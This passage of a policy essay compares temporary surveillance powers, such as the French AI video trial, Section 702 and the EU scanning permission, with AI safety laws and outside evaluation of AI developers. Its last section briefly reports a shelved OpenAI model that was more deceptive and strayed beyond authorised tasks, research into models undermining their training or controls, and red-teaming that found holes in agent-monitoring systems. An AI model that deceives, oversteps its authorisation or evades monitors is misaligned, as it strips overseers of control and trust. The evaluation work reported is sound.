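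A ministerial order will list the kinds of place concerned. La Quadrature du Net had not seen one by September and thought it could affect every town in France. It noted that officials had found enough risk to justify using the software at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches. The group did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue.

The widening has a reasonable technical defence, since cameras that stay in one place can be calibrated properly and the committee found that the tool worked better with time. But it also removes the limit to short events that made the earlier use a trial. Software that watched a crowd for the length of a festival under the 2023 law may now watch the area around a station or museum for years, and most of the people passing through will be commuters.

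The expiry date forced Parliament to vote, as Lauenroth would expect, but the changes since 2023 have lengthened and broadened the power. A trial planned for 22 months could last about seven years, with a break after March 2025. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps. The extensions could also have happened without such a plan, because a short trial produces uncertain results, which are a reason to continue it.

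Better evidence could break this cycle. The committee had found that fire and fall detection performed very badly and that three other functions had uncertain or uneven results. An extension could have required each of these five to reach a stated accuracy by a set date or be dropped, with people watching a sample of footage in full to count the events the software missed.

### New trials in the same law

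The Ripost law also created a three-year AI trial. Article 15 bis of the text that Parliament adopted, published by the Sénat, lets intelligence staff in the police and gendarmerie run software on data from number-plate cameras. The software looks for vehicle movements that might reveal organised crime or theft, such as one car repeatedly making the same trip shortly before another.

Parliament copied several safeguards from the video trial. The software may only raise alerts, may not use photographs of the people in the car, and may not connect automatically to databases other than those already linked to the plate cameras. Staff may analyse each record for four months.

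The evaluation is better designed than the first in one respect, because the law specifies the figures to report. These include how much data the police collected, how many suspicious movements the software detected and how many investigations followed, so readers could work out how many alerts led to no investigation. The justice ministry must also write a section on whether the tool helped the courts.

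Other parts are weaker. The law does not set up an independent committee. The report is due any time in the last six months of the trial, so it could reach Parliament too late to influence a decision. The decree setting the search criteria, the number of cameras and the roads they cover will remain secret. Only the general direction of the CNIL's opinion on it will be public.

The same text contained two smaller trials with different timetables:

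| Trial | Length | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of number-plate data | 3 years | In the last 6 months |
| Front cameras on trains | 3 years | Within 2 years |
| Cameras on road maintenance vehicles, with software to warn of dangerous driving | 5 years | At least 6 months before the end |

Parliament gave itself a year to consider the evidence on train cameras used to prevent and analyse accidents, but possibly no time to consider the evidence on tracking cars to gather intelligence.

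### Facial recognition by British police

The French trial forbids live facial recognition. This technology films people walking past a camera, turns each face into a set of measurements and compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. Neither force had a specific law to rely on, so they used their general common-law power to prevent crime, together with data protection law and a code on surveillance cameras. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts South Wales Police received were wrong.

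Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that the cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
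- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate, because it had wrongly assumed that there was no such interference.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not ban the technology, and they thought its use on the two occasions had been proportionate. They also accepted that local police policies could supply the missing limits without an Act of Parliament, which made the fault easy to correct. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance in March 2022, more than five and a half years after the first use. This gave forces written criteria for watchlists and locations, largely drawn up by the police themselves.

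Supporters of early use can point to later results from the Metropolitan Police, which reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. That is a large improvement on Cardiff, and the police could hardly have learned to run the system without using it. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The sample is too small to prove bias, but the result justifies further testing.

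Outside supervision did not grow at the same rate. The post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose holder encourages police forces to follow the camera code, was empty for most of a year from August 2024, while forces expanded their use of the technology.

In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar tools, including a possible new oversight body. The consultation closed in February 2026. In January, while it was still open, ministers announced that the number of vans fitted with live facial recognition would rise from ten to fifty.

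In late 2026 Britain still had no dedicated statute in force, and a system that began as a trial at one carnival had operated for ten years under general powers. Since it had no expiry date, Parliament never had to vote on it. The three votes on the French trial led to extensions, but members had to record their support, and the government had to publish the figures from Cannes.

### American agencies and "high-impact" AI

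In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, told them to adopt a common set of minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the systems, although they could ask for extensions and waivers.

That deadline passed, but the rules did not last. President Trump ordered a revision soon after taking office, and on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced them with a new memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Many of the safeguards survived. Agencies must:

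- test a system before they deploy it
- assess its likely effects, and monitor it for problems
- train the staff who use it and keep people in control
- offer those affected a way to appeal where appropriate

Agencies had 365 days to put these practices in place, until 3 April 2026, sixteen months after the original deadline. Each new administration can reset the deadline in the same way, because the rules are an instruction from the president's office, not a statute.

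Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025, within weeks of the new memorandum. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns possible names and immigration details. The public learned of the app in June, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, listed the app as high-impact in the inventory of AI systems it published in January 2026. The memorandum called for an impact assessment before deployment, but according to ICE's entry, both the assessment and the arrangements for monitoring the app were still in progress. Customs and Border Protection, which also used the app, said it had sufficient monitoring in place.

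The inventory did let outsiders compare an agency's conduct with the rule. By then, however, officers had used the app widely. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that month that officers had run it more than 100,000 times. At that rate, they would have run it more than 130,000 times between May 2025 and the April deadline. In one case, 404 Media reported, the app returned two different names for the same woman. Testing cannot prevent every such error, but officers can use the results to judge how much to trust a match.

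Supporters of the app can reasonably argue that a correct match could shorten a street stop, since officers may detain someone they cannot identify while they check. But this benefit depends on the app's accuracy, which the missing assessment should have examined.

The three technologies reached the public in a different order:

| System | First use | Specific rules | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| French video trial | March 2024 | Law and decree, May and August 2023 | Rules about 6 months before use |
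| British live facial recognition | August 2016 | National police guidance, March 2022 | Rules more than 5½ years after use |
| ICE's face recognition app | May 2025 | Minimum practices due April 2026 | Full compliance due almost 11 months after use |

The French row starts with the authorised trial and leaves out the systems that cities had bought earlier.

The American memorandum is stricter than the French law in one respect, because an agency that does not meet the minimum practices is supposed to stop using the system, whereas the French software could remain in use even if it was bad at detecting fires. But the agency largely decides for itself whether it has complied. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The officer can also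 certify small pilots as exempt. An immigration agency that considers an app essential to its work therefore has to persuade only its own department to grant a waiver.

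## What happens when a temporary power runs out

Legislators have renewed most of the temporary powers described so far, sometimes with only hours to spare, so there is little evidence about what happens when one ends. Two expired in 2026. The EU's permission for companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse ended on 3 April, and Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' communications, ended on 12 June. Officials warned of serious harm in both cases.

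### Europe's scanning permission

Some email and messaging companies check users' private messages for child sexual abuse. One method, called hashing, turns a picture into a digital signature and compares it with the signatures of abuse images that a child protection organisation has verified. Companies can also use AI to look in text for signs that an adult is grooming a child.

Until December 2020, only general data protection law governed companies' scanning of messages and emails for child sexual abuse. On 21 December, a new legal definition brought messaging and webmail under the EU's stricter rules on the confidentiality of communications, and the scanning lost its legal basis. The EU restored that basis the following July with an interim authorisation. In between, EU-related reports to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects companies' reports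 of abuse, fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026).

The permanent law meant to replace the interim one took much longer than planned. The European Commission proposed it in May 2022, and Parliament was ready to negotiate by November 2023, but the Council, which represents the national governments, did not settle its position until November 2025. The EU had extended the interim law in 2024, to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission asked to extend it by two more years.

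On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for an extension to 3 August 2027 that was narrower than the Commission's proposal, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* records. The Council wanted the Commission's text unchanged. Talks reached an impasse on 16 March, and a spokesperson complained that members of Parliament had insisted on changing the scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). On 26 March Parliament rejected the Commission's version by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions.

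The permission ended even though the governments and most members of Parliament wanted some scanning to continue. They could not agree on how much before the law expired, so all of it ended.

### Scanning without permission

Catherine de Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Heise's *Chat control* reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, companies could no longer search private communications for abuse without a legal basis.

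Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued scanning after the permission expired. Their joint statement, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (Microsoft, 2026), called the lapse an "irresponsible failure" and promised that they would "continue to take voluntary action". The expiry also removed the special conditions the EU had attached to scanning.

Most of the evidence on how the lapse affected the number of reports comes from Germany, where people disagree about the effect. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in late June that the federal criminal police (BKA) were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month and that the lapse had changed nothing. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, spoke of a noticeable decrease in NCMEC reports, though osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse* gives no figure.

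Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child abuse commissioner recorded 205,728 NCMEC tips in 2024, or about 17,100 a month (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). If 2024 is a fair baseline, the fall in 2026 was smaller than the 58 per cent fall across the EU in 2020 and 2021, which would have left about 7,200 tips a month. But 10,000 a month would still be 42 per cent below the 2024 average, so Meister's figure is compatible with the decrease that Münch described. The tips probably also include material from public websites, which the EU permission never covered, and this would hide part of any fall in reports from private messages.

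Reports are unlikely to fall by more than half unless large services stop scanning, and this time four of them had said they would continue. The harm was probably smaller than child protection groups feared partly because companies ignored the lapse. The German figures are therefore poor evidence that the police can do without scanning.

### A majority against, and a law anyway

In late June the governments moved to revive the permission, although Euronews warned in *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) that this could derail talks on the permanent law. Parliament's president also wanted to revive it, using a procedure that Meister called unprecedented. Members voted 331 to 304 to treat the matter as urgent, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*.

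EU bills can go through two readings with different voting rules. At first reading in March, opponents needed only more votes than supporters. At second reading in July, rejecting or amending the Council's text took an absolute majority of 360 members (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse online*, 2026). On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted to keep it. The opponents had three more votes than in March but were 46 short of the majority they needed.

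Members did find enough votes to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the governments accepted the change on 23 July. The new permission took effect on 31 July, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, after a gap of 118 days.

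Supporters of expiry dates, such as Lauenroth, value them because the side that wants the power has to win the vote. In the EU that was true only until the second reading. The law lapsed in April because of deadlock, then returned in July after its opponents fell short of the 360 votes they needed to block it.

The lapse nevertheless changed the law. Parliament got its exclusion for encrypted messages, and the Council got the date it wanted, 3 April 2028. Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, opposed another temporary law because it wanted a permanent one, but welcomed the amendments, according to ALDE Party's *The fight for child protection and online privacy continues* (2026).

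The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), requires companies to assess a scanning tool's privacy risks and consult a data protection authority before using it. A person must also confirm any newly found image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. However, a company that was already using a tool without completing the consultation may continue for eight months, until about the end of March 2027, if it starts consulting within a month and cooperates. A company that scanned throughout the lapse could qualify, so here too a tool can be in use before the required consultation is complete.

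Companies must publish their first reports, including how often their tools were wrong, within six months. The Commission's report is due after eighteen months, at the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before the permission expires. In 2026, the fifteen weeks between the Commission's proposal and the deadline were not enough to reach an agreement, so if the EU needs another extension, the Commission will probably have to propose it before its own report is ready.

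Legislators could avoid this by finishing the permanent law. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They had not settled whether companies may look for new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve the scanning. Their next session was due on 8 December.

### How Section 702 ended

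Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress moved the date to 30 April and then to 12 June while members argued about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. One House bill would have extended the power unchanged, while a Senate bill would have required the warrant and reduced the range of companies that must help.

By early June members of Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence, one of the two officials who certify Section 702 surveillance. Democrats who normally support the power refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's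 choice, and John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said that the country did not need "a weaponized DNI".

Both chambers tried and failed to extend the power that week, then left Washington. The day before the deadline, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent Director, but said Pulte would still serve for a short while. Section 702 had never lapsed before, apart from a few hours in April 2024.

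If the law had been permanent, members who distrusted Pulte could have objected, but they would have had no renewal vote to withhold. The expiry date let them respond to who would be using the power, which is a strong argument for having one. A supporter of permanent powers could reply that a dispute over one appointment ended a programme whose value hardly anyone involved denied.

### Why collection continued

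The surveillance continued after the lapse because the FISA court approves it for up to a year at a time, and the government's directives requiring companies to help depend on that approval. Members of Congress and their aides said the court last gave its approval in March 2026.

Congress had written transition rules for an expiry. Any order, authorisation or directive in force when the power ends stays in force until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court keeps its authority over this surveillance, and companies keep their legal protection from lawsuits. Collection could therefore continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse.

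In June, people disagreed about whether companies would go along with this. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called it a "dangerous assumption" that the programme would run smoothly, and predicted lawsuits that could temporarily stop collection, News From The States reported. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, did not think the lapse was a "horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension, especially just before the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this surveillance, so even a short interruption could matter.

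Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for privacy reforms, thought the risk was limited. A company that refuses to comply can be fined $250,000 a day, and the FISA court must resolve a challenge within 30 days. A 2007 forerunner of Section 702 expired while the government was asking the court to make a company obey a directive. In 2008 the court set a precedent by ruling, under very similar transition rules, that the directive was still binding and that judges could still enforce it.

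Gerstell and Goitein largely agreed on the facts, and both expected challenges to fail. They disagreed about whether a small risk was worth taking to win reforms. Reporting in November still described the agencies as free to collect until the following March, which suggests there was no general shutdown, but a brief interruption at one company might well stay classified.

The more serious loss would come after 17 March. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, so officials would have to stop monitoring many of them or find another way to do it. On 6 June, Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify those targets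 and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. If a president signed such an order, the surveillance could continue with less outside oversight than Congress had required.

### The race to renew before January

In July Congress seemed in no hurry to restore the power, but the midterm elections in November changed that. Democrats won both chambers, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes this as a way to avoid the reforms that the new majority would probably want.

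Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported an early renewal for much the same reason. He said that if Congress waited until early 2027, members would be renewing "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who had lost the 2012 votes on reporting and declassification, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. He opposed renewing the power before January without major changes.

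Congress had already renewed surveillance powers through defence bills in 2009 and 2023. Using another defence bill would let members restore Section 702 without a separate vote on it, although the lapse had forced them to say publicly what they would accept in exchange.

### Two older lapses

The last temporary Patriot Act powers expired on 15 March 2020, although majorities in both chambers supported renewing them. The House passed a renewal by 278 votes to 136 four days before the deadline, and the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16 in May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the House never held a final vote on the Senate's bill.

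The FBI could still use the powers in investigations that began before the deadline, and for offences that began or occurred before it. For newer cases, Section 215 went back to the narrow list of businesses it had covered before 2001. The exception for older cases has no end date, so an investigation of a foreign spy service that agents opened in 2015 could still justify new orders ten years later.

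The effect of the lapse is hard to measure. The National Security Agency had already shut down its reformed phone records programme in 2019, and the government had never used its power to monitor lone terrorists. Investigators could also get many business records through subpoenas or national security letters. Some new investigations may have been slower or weaker because of the lapse, but agents who switched to another tool would leave little sign of the switch.

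Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 contained two powers that would expire after about five years unless Parliament extended them. Investigative hearings let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism offences, and preventive arrest let police hold someone without charge for up to three days. By 2007 police had never used preventive arrest, and prosecutors had sought only one investigative hearing, over the 1985 Air India bombing.

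On 27 February 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted by 159 to 124 against extending the powers for three years. Stephen Harper's minority Conservative government wanted to keep them. The Liberals had created the powers in government but opposed them in opposition, much as Labour did with Britain's temporary powers. The exception for existing cases allowed only hearings already under way before a judge to be completed.

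Canada went without the powers for more than six years. The Commons voted to restore them on 24 April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police arrested two men over a plot to derail a passenger train. Police made those arrests without either power. An investigative hearing might still have helped in a case that police never solved, so this does not prove that the powers were useless. But nothing in those six years clearly confirmed the government's 2007 warning that losing them would endanger the public.

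### What continuation does to a deadline

A continuation provision lets officials carry on with some existing activity after a power expires. The four laws handled this very differently:

| Expired power | What the law let continue | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU scanning permission | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Section 702 | Surveillance the FISA court had already approved | Until 17 March 2027 |
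| Patriot Act powers | Investigations and offences that began earlier | No end date |
| Canada's two powers | Hearings already before a judge | Until they finished |

Under these provisions, supporters of renewal can no longer credibly say that a power will vanish overnight, and critics can no longer stop it by refusing to vote for renewal. In June 2026 the provisions helped the critics more. The Brennan Center told members that surveillance would not "go dark" and that they therefore did not need to accept a bill without reforms. If collection had been about to stop that Friday, more members might have voted for another clean extension.

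The pressure returned as the new date approached. Himes and Rounds were pressing for a vote in November because the new Congress would have only about ten weeks before the court's approval ran out. Letting the power continue for a fixed period had therefore postponed most of the pressure and moved the real decision past an election. The Patriot Act's exception, by contrast, sets no date by which the remaining investigations must stop, and Congress has still not restored those powers more than six years after they lapsed.

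A complete stop does not reliably produce a better decision either. The EU's law ended overnight, and within four months the governments had brought it back, although a majority in the European Parliament voted against it. Canada's powers also ended almost completely, but its Parliament did not restore them for six years. The difference is probably how much people thought they were losing. Many investigators relied on reports from scanning, while hardly any Canadian officers had used the powers that expired.

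One advantage of continuation for the people under surveillance is that the safeguards stay in force. Section 702 collection stayed under the FISA court and the rules Congress had written, whereas the companies that kept scanning in Europe did so after the special safeguards had expired. Continuation also gives agencies time to prepare individual applications or wind down a programme safely.

The drawback is that officials can influence how long collection continues after the power lapses. The government obtained its latest approval in March 2026, a month before the law was then due to expire. If it had last sought approval the previous June, collection would have stopped almost as soon as the power lapsed. A government that renews its yearly approval shortly before the law expires can therefore keep collecting for most of another year, even if Congress does not extend the law.

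## AI developers and evaluation rules that start later

American agencies will have to stop most Section 702 collection in March 2027 unless Congress acts. AI companies face no such deadline, because in most places no law bars them from releasing a general AI model (one that people can use for many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots). Legislators therefore have no authorisation to withhold or let expire, and must pass a law if they want checks. The EU and three American states have done so, but the duties, enforcement and independent audits often start on different dates.

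### Europe's moving deadline

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but lawmakers spread its duties over several years. The rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone tools used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and a year later for safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. Technical standards were supposed to show companies how to comply, but the bodies writing them were late, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

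In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements bind them. This is reasonable, since companies cannot easily comply while the standards are unfinished. But when Britain's code of practice on encrypted data was late, the Home Office delayed the power itself, so investigators had to wait. The EU instead delayed companies' duties, which lets them keep selling hiring software before the protections for the job applicants it ranks take effect.

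The 487-day delay can also permanently exempt more systems from the duties. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting them. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before 2 August 2026 to do this. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

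The same regulation tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also gave the AI Office the power to order access to some companies' AI systems, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover.

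Most high-risk systems will still not need outside approval before sale. Among stand-alone uses, the regulation currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, so a company selling a CV-screening tool judges its own compliance.

The new dates may not hold either. The preamble calls for the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time" but gives no date for the standards. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in late 2027.

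### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first among the three states. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect the same day as New York's law.

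DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. They must also publish transparency reports and send officials risk assessments and reports of serious safety incidents. A company has 15 days to report such an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

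None of these laws requires official approval before a release. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report must describe the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. The audit is annual and applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

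| Rules | Duties begin | Regulator can enforce | Outside audit or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general AI models | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | If the AI Office chooses |
| EU, high-risk uses | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 | Before sale, for some biometric systems |
| EU, high-risk products | 2 Aug 2028 | 2 Aug 2028 | Before sale, for some products |
| California | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | None required |
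| New York | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | None required |
| Illinois | 1 Jan 2027, frameworks 1 Jan 2028 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2028 |

The length of the gap in Illinois depends on the duty it is measured from. The state requires transparency reports 365 days before audits, while the framework provisions begin on the same day as the audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the same large developers have had to follow published frameworks under California's law since January 2026, two years before any state requires an independent auditor to check one.

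Penalties under the Illinois law are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity from a failed audit may cost the company more.

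Illinois also requires a state agency to list any federal rules, including on audits, that are equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer can then comply with those instead, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

New York came closest to setting up its overseer before its duties began. The RAISE Act created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules. The office had no name when Davis Polk described it, but The Paypers reported that the state had opened registration for developers by November 2026. If the office is ready to act on 1 January, New York's duties will have no gap in oversight, although companies will have released many models before the duties began.

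### Companies checking themselves

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described the basic approach in September 2023. By February 2025 at least eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had published frameworks, according to METR's *Updates*. A typical framework names a dangerous ability and commits the company to stronger safeguards if a model acquires it. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

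METR's reviews of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggest that outside checks on these judgements are useful. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this nearly four months later, a long delay for a threshold meant to give early warning.

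Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they do this too readily when a release is pending. He accepts that they must be able to loosen a rule on good evidence, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. A framework that a company can change without consequence resembles a sunset clause that legislators extend whenever it becomes inconvenient.

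Still, a company's own checks can hold back a model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

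No regulator forced OpenAI to do this, and it gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, so supporters of voluntary checks can fairly cite the case. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could legally have released the model anyway. Outsiders know that one model failed but cannot tell how many others narrowly passed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The six METR staff have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place in the largest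 banks.

Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow, preset categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review and redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms and report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing.

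The first report to come out of the closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. The terms for this report let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced. Those terms may predate the announced categories, since the work began in August. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

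*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has acknowledged strong social ties between some of them and people at AI companies, and has authority that Anthropic can revoke at will. The comparison with banks is weakest on the last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. METR is more financially independent than a typical auditor. It takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the developer will hire its own auditor.

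OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The two embedded evaluation pilots at OpenAI are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators spending four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. The access ends automatically unless OpenAI renews the agreements.

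Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to let credible evaluators in.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right,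 the dispute might have stayed private until the pilot ended.

Government institutes also fill some of the gap. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Anthropic's systems on an ongoing basis, and the company values their expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence. Because they are public bodies, a company cannot choose their staff or set their budgets. But a company that disliked the findings could end the collaboration, and the public sees only what the institutes and the company publish.

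Access that AI developers granted voluntarily has produced results that no law would yet have required. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

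### What carries over from surveillance

Like the overseers of surveillance powers, the evaluators depend on the organisation they examine and may see evidence they cannot share. The American privacy board depended on a president who could dismiss its members. Members of Congress who read the classified paper on phone records in 2010 could not describe it in debate, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Unlike the members of Congress, METR could tell readers that the company had withheld the evidence and why.

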